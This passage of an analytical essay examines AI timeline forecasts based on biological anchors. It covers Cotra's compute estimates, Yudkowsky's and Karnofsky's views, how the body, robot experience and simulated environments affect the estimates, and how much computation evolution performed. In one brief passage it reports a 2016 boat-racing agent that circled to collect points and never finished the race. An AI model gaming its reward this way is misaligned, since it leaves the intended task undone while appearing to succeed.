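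Better algorithms also change the comparison with a lifetime, because Cotra's anchors estimate the compute needed with 2020 methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 could do what would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. That is more than even her adjusted lifetime median of 10²⁸. Her test for a transformative model was that it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, and growth was far below that. This makes the adjusted anchor less likely to be right, but doesn't refute it, because the anchor allowed for a good chance that more compute would be needed.

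The evidence on horizon length is harder to interpret. Alexander thinks the short horizon has been ruled out, because measurements by the research group METR show that AI systems have progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, without becoming AGI. But METR measures how long a task would take a person, while Cotra's horizon is how long it takes during training to find out whether a change has helped. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon. If such a model can then do work that takes people hours, that gives some support to Cotra's suggestion that training on short tasks can teach the skills needed for longer ones.

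### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks it was a mistake to start from biology at all. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with an imaginary conversation in 1988 with Hans Moravec, who had just predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky objects that a machine built differently from a brain uses resources differently, so the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to what the machine will need. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would have been silly to expect human-level AI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. Carlsmith's comparison of steel and brick bridges raises a similar difficulty.

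Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that made the calculation irrelevant. Cotra had estimated how much computing 2020's methods would need, allowing for gradual improvements. He thought that if those methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, people would probably discover something better before then.

Cotra's defenders accept much of this. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, says he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses people have found, and thinks Cotra mostly does too. He values the method for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much that a machine needn't resemble a brain. If training one enormous network would work, the date when someone can afford it is a rough upper limit, because a cleverer method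 could only bring the date forward.

The defence depends on whether the enormous network would work. Cotra gave a 90 per cent chance that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough with 2020's algorithms. Her main evidence was that networks had learned to see and to control movement with far less computing than evolution used. That is a good reason to doubt that 10⁴¹ FLOP is necessary, but weaker evidence that it would be enough for abilities no network had yet shown. An upper limit is also a strange best guess, and Epoch AI notes that Cotra did take 2050 as her median. Yudkowsky could reasonably say that if better methods can only bring the date forward, her median was too late by her own reasoning.

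Alexander thinks progress has been as smooth and measurable as Cotra expected, and that nothing since 2020 amounts to the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. But he also thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050, because deep learning has produced results sooner than Cotra predicted.

A reply to Alexander, also from 2026, argued that this was too generous to Cotra. Since 2024, AI companies have improved their models partly by letting them do more computing while they answer a question. Each new GPT model had previously used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. The reply counted this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Others answered that the extra computing soon costs more than hiring a person to do the work, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. The new method has added to large-scale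 training without making it obsolete.

The reply makes a better point about combining guesses. If someone multiplies five quantities, each wrong by a factor of about two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of between four and five. This is why rough estimates often work surprisingly well. This cancellation doesn't help when one of the quantities could be wrong by a factor of a billion, as Cotra's horizon length could, or when there is no good reason to think one of the anchors is relevant. Alexander observes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the medium horizon gives nearly the same forecast. The forecast is therefore stable, but the medium horizon could still be wrong.

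Nobody has yet built the system Cotra was forecasting, so the evidence so far has tested her assumptions about growth much more than her anchors. Even if AGI arrived in 2030, that would be poor evidence that she had measured how much compute a mind requires, because when effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the predicted date by only about three years.

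## What do the body and its surroundings add to the estimate?

Leaving out the parts of the brain that serve the body would lower the estimate by roughly a factor of ten at most, which moves the predicted date by only about a year. Accounting for the body's role in learning and evolution could raise the estimate by far more, because a machine may need experience of the physical world to learn from, and human brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years in animals with bodies.

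### Leaving out the cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the head beneath the cortex, helps coordinate movement. It contains about 69 billion neurons, or 80 per cent of the brain's total. Yet a very small number of people don't have one, and Carlsmith cites reports that some of them have normal or nearly normal intelligence. Other researchers dispute those reports. People without a cerebellum can have trouble controlling their movements, and some have severe cognitive problems.

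Leaving out the cerebellum removes 80 per cent of the brain's neurons but probably cuts the estimate by much less, because those neurons are likely to need less computing than the rest. The cerebellum makes up only about 10 per cent of the brain's mass and uses less than 10 per cent of its energy. Most of its neurons seem to have comparatively few synapses, and signals at synapses account for most of the computing in many of Carlsmith's estimates. If the cerebellum's share of the computing is close to its share of the energy, leaving it out lowers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s only to about 9 × 10¹⁴.

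Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere of the brain to stop severe epileptic seizures. In a study that Carlsmith cites, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 such patients. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a hemisphere that causes severe seizures may have contributed little before the operation.

Suppose a machine could do without both the cerebellum and one hemisphere. The rest of the brain contains about 8.5 billion of its 86 billion neurons, a tenfold reduction, but uses about 45 per cent of its energy, a reduction of little more than twofold. Carlsmith doubts that the real reduction would reach tenfold. His estimate is meant to cover everything a brain can do, and some tasks, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, probably depend on the cerebellum. He would also be surprised if evolution had kept large unnecessary parts of an organ that uses so much energy.

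A machine that only writes software doesn't need the steady hands that calligraphy requires, and evolution may have kept the cerebellum for that kind of control. It is therefore reasonable to leave the cerebellum out of the estimate for such a machine, but even a tenfold reduction is small compared with Carlsmith's range, in which the highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest.

Some circuits that serve the body may also be easy to replace. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce the rhythms that drive its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of this circuit and found that cells with very different properties could produce much the same rhythm. Carlsmith suspects that a program could produce it without modelling any neurons. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, cautioned him that the cells' biology also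 helps the animal switch smoothly between rhythms, and that most models can't reproduce this switching.

A brain also has to fit inside a skull, run on food, and grow from instructions in the genome. Carlsmith thinks engineers who don't face these limits might do the same work with less computing, but nobody knows how much less.

Signals from the rest of the body could raise the estimate slightly. The gut has a few hundred million neurons, less than 1 per cent as many as the brain. Christopher Moore and Rosa Cao have proposed that blood flow helps to process information, for example by warming or cooling neurons and delivering chemicals to them. Most experts seem to think that blood only supplies and cleans the brain. If Moore and Cao are right, modelling the effect would still take little compute, because changes in blood flow take hundreds of milliseconds and affect large groups of neurons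 at once.

### Why is folding a shirt so hard?

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it difficult because they are still bad at it, not necessarily because it takes a lot of computing.

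Moravec's paradox doesn't raise Carlsmith's estimate, which covers the whole brain and so includes the computing used for movement. If Moravec is right, a machine that only has to reason may need less computing than that, since much of the brain's computing would be for other things.

It is hard to tell how much computation the brain needs to move the body. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that various kinds of human movement convey only about 10 to 40 bits a second. But a small output can take a lot of computation to produce. Finding the prime factors of one 240-digit number, which contains only about 800 bits, took the equivalent of one processor core running for 900 years. Brains don't appear to do anything like that to move a hand, but we can't rule it out from the number of bits alone.

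There is also a simpler explanation for why machines learned to write essays before they could fold shirts. People had already written trillions of words that a program could easily copy. Nobody had kept a comparable record of what hands do, and a video of shirt folding doesn't record how hard each finger presses.

### A lifetime of robot experience

Roboticists used to build a separate module for each job, usually one for vision and others for planning and control. Many now train a single large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The network has usually already learned from text and pictures on the internet, so it doesn't need data from a robot to learn what a cup looks like.

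In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a model of this sort, called π0.5, in homes where it had not trained. Its robots could do chores such as putting dishes in a sink. The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the internet. Later that year, Generalist AI announced that it had collected 270,000 hours of data on handling objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Both accounts come from the companies themselves.

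That 270,000 hours happens to be almost exactly the length of Cotra's lifetime anchor, so a brain-sized system would need only about 10²⁴ FLOP to practise for that long. That is a five-hundredth of the largest published estimate for a training run in 2025. Gathering 500 times as much experience at 10,000 hours a week would take about 260 years. Smaller robot models use even less compute. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, was trained on 970,000 recorded demonstrations with 64 chips for 14 days. At the chips' maximum speed, that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the earlier training of the language model it started from.

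On these figures, experience was scarcer than computing. A company could use some of the spare computing to train a bigger network or train repeatedly on each recording, but neither would give the robot experience with kinds of objects it had never handled.

Real bodies are slow because they gather only one second of experience per second. Cotra's short-horizon anchor requires about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ pieces of practice, each lasting 32 seconds. Gathering all of it with robots would take about 660 million of them working nonstop for a year. Robots do have an advantage over children, because they can all share what any one of them learns.

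Simulation can run faster than real time, but simulating the world also takes compute. The building game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, according to Sempere (2022) in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. A world of that quality would add only 0.05% to the compute used by a learner that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Simulating the learner's own body would also take little compute if its parts were rigid. A passive walker's legs move without any computation, but a simulation has to calculate their mechanics. Suppose a simulated body has 100 parts and each takes 10,000 operations, 1,000 times a second. The total is 10⁹ FLOP/s, a millionth of what the learner uses. Cloth, skin and wet soap are far harder to simulate than blocks. Simulating a world accurately enough to teach someone to fold a shirt could take more compute than the learner uses, though it isn't clear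 how accurate the simulation would have to be.

A system that never handles objects might not need this experience, and even one that does could learn much of what it needs from recordings. So a body could add almost nothing or a great deal to the compute needed for learning within one lifetime, but the more immediate constraint has been the robots and time required.

### A billion years of worms

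Evolution could add vastly more. Cotra's evolution anchor, the computing done by all nervous systems so far, assumes that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Sempere quotes her calculation, which multiplies three rough guesses:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. That is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor of two makes little difference here. The number of animals is based on nematodes, small worms that include *C. elegans*. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² are probably alive at any time. At 10⁴ FLOP/s each, 10²¹ worms perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform nearly as much, but the human population was tiny for most of history, so Cotra took a worm as the average ancestor.

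Cotra's figure of 10⁴ FLOP/s for a worm looks low if compute scales with the number of neurons. If a human brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each neuron needs about 12,000 FLOP/s. At that rate, the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* would need about 3.5 million FLOP/s, 350 times Cotra's figure. Her figure is more reasonable if compute depends on synapses, since a worm's neurons have far fewer of them than a person's.

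Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to account for other animals, giving 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating these for a billion years would take about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP with the coarsest models they mention and about 3 × 10⁵¹ with the most detailed. They give the computing speed needed to finish in a year, and their printed minimum is 1,000 times lower than their own inputs imply. Cotra's anchor is therefore near the bottom of the range their method produces.

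Nobody could perform 10⁴¹ FLOP any time soon. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grew at that rate from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would take about 36 years to reach the anchor. Power would become a problem long before then. An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and uses 700 watts, so 10⁴¹ FLOP on H100s would take 7 × 10²⁸ joules, more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 10,000 years.

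The anchor also has an odd consequence, which Ahuja and Schmidt point out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the world's worms would perform in two seconds. If the number of operations were a good guide to the resulting intelligence, GPT-4 should be able to do about as much as evolution achieved in two seconds. Most of the worms' computation obviously went into keeping the worms alive rather than into producing intelligence.

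### Does the world count too?

Sempere objects that the anchor includes the animals' neurons but not their surroundings. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so anyone who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate the world as well. A program that learns Go by playing against itself also needs a simulated board. Simulating the board takes almost no compute, but simulating a planet might take a substantial amount.

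Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of how much compute simulating the environment would add. Running Minecraft for the whole period would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a supercomputer that simulates the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible next to a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

These low figures depend on every animal sharing a single world. If 10²¹ worms share one copy of Minecraft, the computer can perform about one operation per worm every 60 years to simulate their surroundings. If every worm needed its own copy, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Sempere is right to leave the size of the correction open, given this range.

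At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom:

10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms each × 10⁶ for other life and its surroundings × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

This allows one operation per atom per second, which is much too few. A trillion updates per atom per second would bring the total to 10⁷², and even that rate was too slow for the thermostat's metal strip.

Ege Erdil took a different approach, starting from the energy available to life. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain it, the calculation runs as follows.

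1. The Earth has about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of energy to use each year.
2. Landauer's principle would allow that much energy to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits at 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of outer space.
3. The Earth's surface is about 100 times as warm, which reduces the number a hundredfold. Erdil also divides by 100 to 1,000 because one operation erases many bits, by 10,000 to 100,000 because real systems are less efficient than the limit, and by 100 to 1,000 because most of the energy did nothing for evolution.
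4. That leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt thought it more realistic to assume that evolution turned energy into computing no more efficiently than a person does. They got an upper limit of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the whole body's. It is hard to see how they got these figures. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of Erdil's energy would give 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so their limits must depend on other assumptions. They describe the work as a draft and say that converting energy into FLOP this way might be fundamentally flawed.

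| What the estimate includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Energy, used as efficiently as a human body | at most 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Energy, used as efficiently as a human brain | at most 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| All animals' neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| The same, with one shared simulated world | 10⁴¹ |
| Energy, starting from Landauer's principle (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| All animals' neurons, with a Minecraft for each animal | 5 × 10⁴⁸ |
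| Every atom, once a second | 10⁶⁰ |

The energy calculations don't answer Sempere's objection either, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. For example, accurately simulating the air around a falling leaf takes far more energy than the fall does.

Shulman and Bostrom agree that evolution had a realistic world "for free" and that simulating an exact copy of it would take far too much computation. Using robots in the real world instead wouldn't work, since they would evolve in real time and might take millions of years to repeat important steps. But Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. Engineers could design an environment that rewarded reasoning and left out details such as the weather.

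This seems right as advice to engineers, but it changes what the anchor measures. The anchor was originally the amount of computing that was enough to produce human intelligence. If engineers replace the world with one of their own design, that history is no longer evidence that the new one will work.

### Was the Earth lucky?

The anchor also assumes that a second run of evolution would produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom point out that whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did. We therefore can't conclude that it was likely just because it happened here. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

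If the Earth was lucky, repeating its history once would probably produce no intelligence. With a one-in-a-million chance, it would take about a million attempts on average, raising the estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil considered this about the largest correction needed. He also gave a reason why no correction might be needed. In the model he used, the very unlikely steps in evolution tend to be evenly spaced, which would put the last of them about 300 million years ago. He thinks the abilities that matter for general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, so they probably weren't among those steps.

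Other intelligent animals provide better evidence, because we would exist to ask the question whether or not they had evolved. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and an untrained crow named Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If such abilities evolved several times, they can't have required extraordinary luck each time.

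Shulman and Bostrom accept that this evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have evolved only once. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. So an improbable step could have come at the beginning or near the end.

They also discuss the principle that, other things being equal, your existence is a reason to believe theories on which there are many observers. If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more observers like us, so the principle makes easy evolution overwhelmingly more probable, even against strong biological evidence. Some philosophers accept the principle. But it seems a suspiciously easy way to learn about biology, and it also implies that if we think the universe could contain infinitely many people like us, we should be certain that it does.

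### Do drives have to evolve again?

Evolution gave babies hunger, fear, curiosity and a liking for company. If a machine needed similar drives to become intelligent, and natural selection were the only way to find them, the estimate would have to include some of evolution's computation.

Shulman and Bostrom don't discuss drives specifically, but they argue that engineers could skip most of what evolution did. A computer runs on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. It doesn't need an immune system either, although much of evolution was a contest between immune systems and parasites. Natural selection often didn't favour intelligence, because a clever brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Engineers could select for intelligence directly.

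They can't say how much computing this would save, but mention factors of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ and 10²⁵ as possibilities. A factor of 10²⁵ would reduce Cotra's anchor to 10¹⁶ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train ResNet-152 to recognise photographs. That is absurdly low, but a factor of 10¹⁰ or even 10¹⁵ is harder to dismiss.

Engineers can write down simple drives, such as the thirst in homeostatic learning, which takes one subtraction to calculate. Choosing drives that lead to the behaviour they want is harder. In 2016 OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle, hitting the same few targets, and never finished the race. Evolution had a very long time to remove such faults from animals.

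Engineers can look for better drives by trial and error. If each attempt takes as much computing as a human lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP, then 1,000 attempts take 10²⁷. This is only twice the largest published estimate for a training run in 2025, and 10¹⁴ times less than the evolution anchor. Nobody knows whether 1,000 attempts would be enough, but unlike evolution, engineers wouldn't be searching blindly, because they already know a good deal about what babies want.

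Dreyfus thought that people discover some of their needs only by living, but a machine that started with a few simple goals might also acquire new ones as it learned. If Jaeger is right that only living things have real needs, even simulated animals produced by rerunning evolution on a computer would have none, because they wouldn't be keeping themselves alive.

### Which number applies?

Each view of the body's role calls for a different estimate. Extra computing can make up for a missing body only where a simulation would work just as well. A faster computer can help a robot plan its steps, but carrying a tray across a real room also requires something to hold the tray. For someone who thinks that consciousness depends on living matter, none of these estimates is useful.

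| Position | What someone must reproduce | Which estimate applies | Could more compute ever be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only task performance counts | The brain's part in each task | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to run, perhaps up to ten times less without the regions that serve the body | Yes, with the right program |
| A body is needed for learning | Experience of acting in the world, from robots, recordings or simulation | The same to run. For training, from about 10²⁴ FLOP for one lifetime to 10⁴¹ or more for evolution, plus any simulated world | Yes, if a simulation can be accurate enough. Otherwise it also takes robots and time |
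| Bodily mechanics do part of the work | A suitable body, or a model of its mechanics | The running estimate covers only the brain. A rigid simulated body adds very little, a soft one much more | In a simulated world, yes. In the real world, it also takes a body |
| Living matter is needed for consciousness | Whatever property of living things consciousness depends on | None | No |
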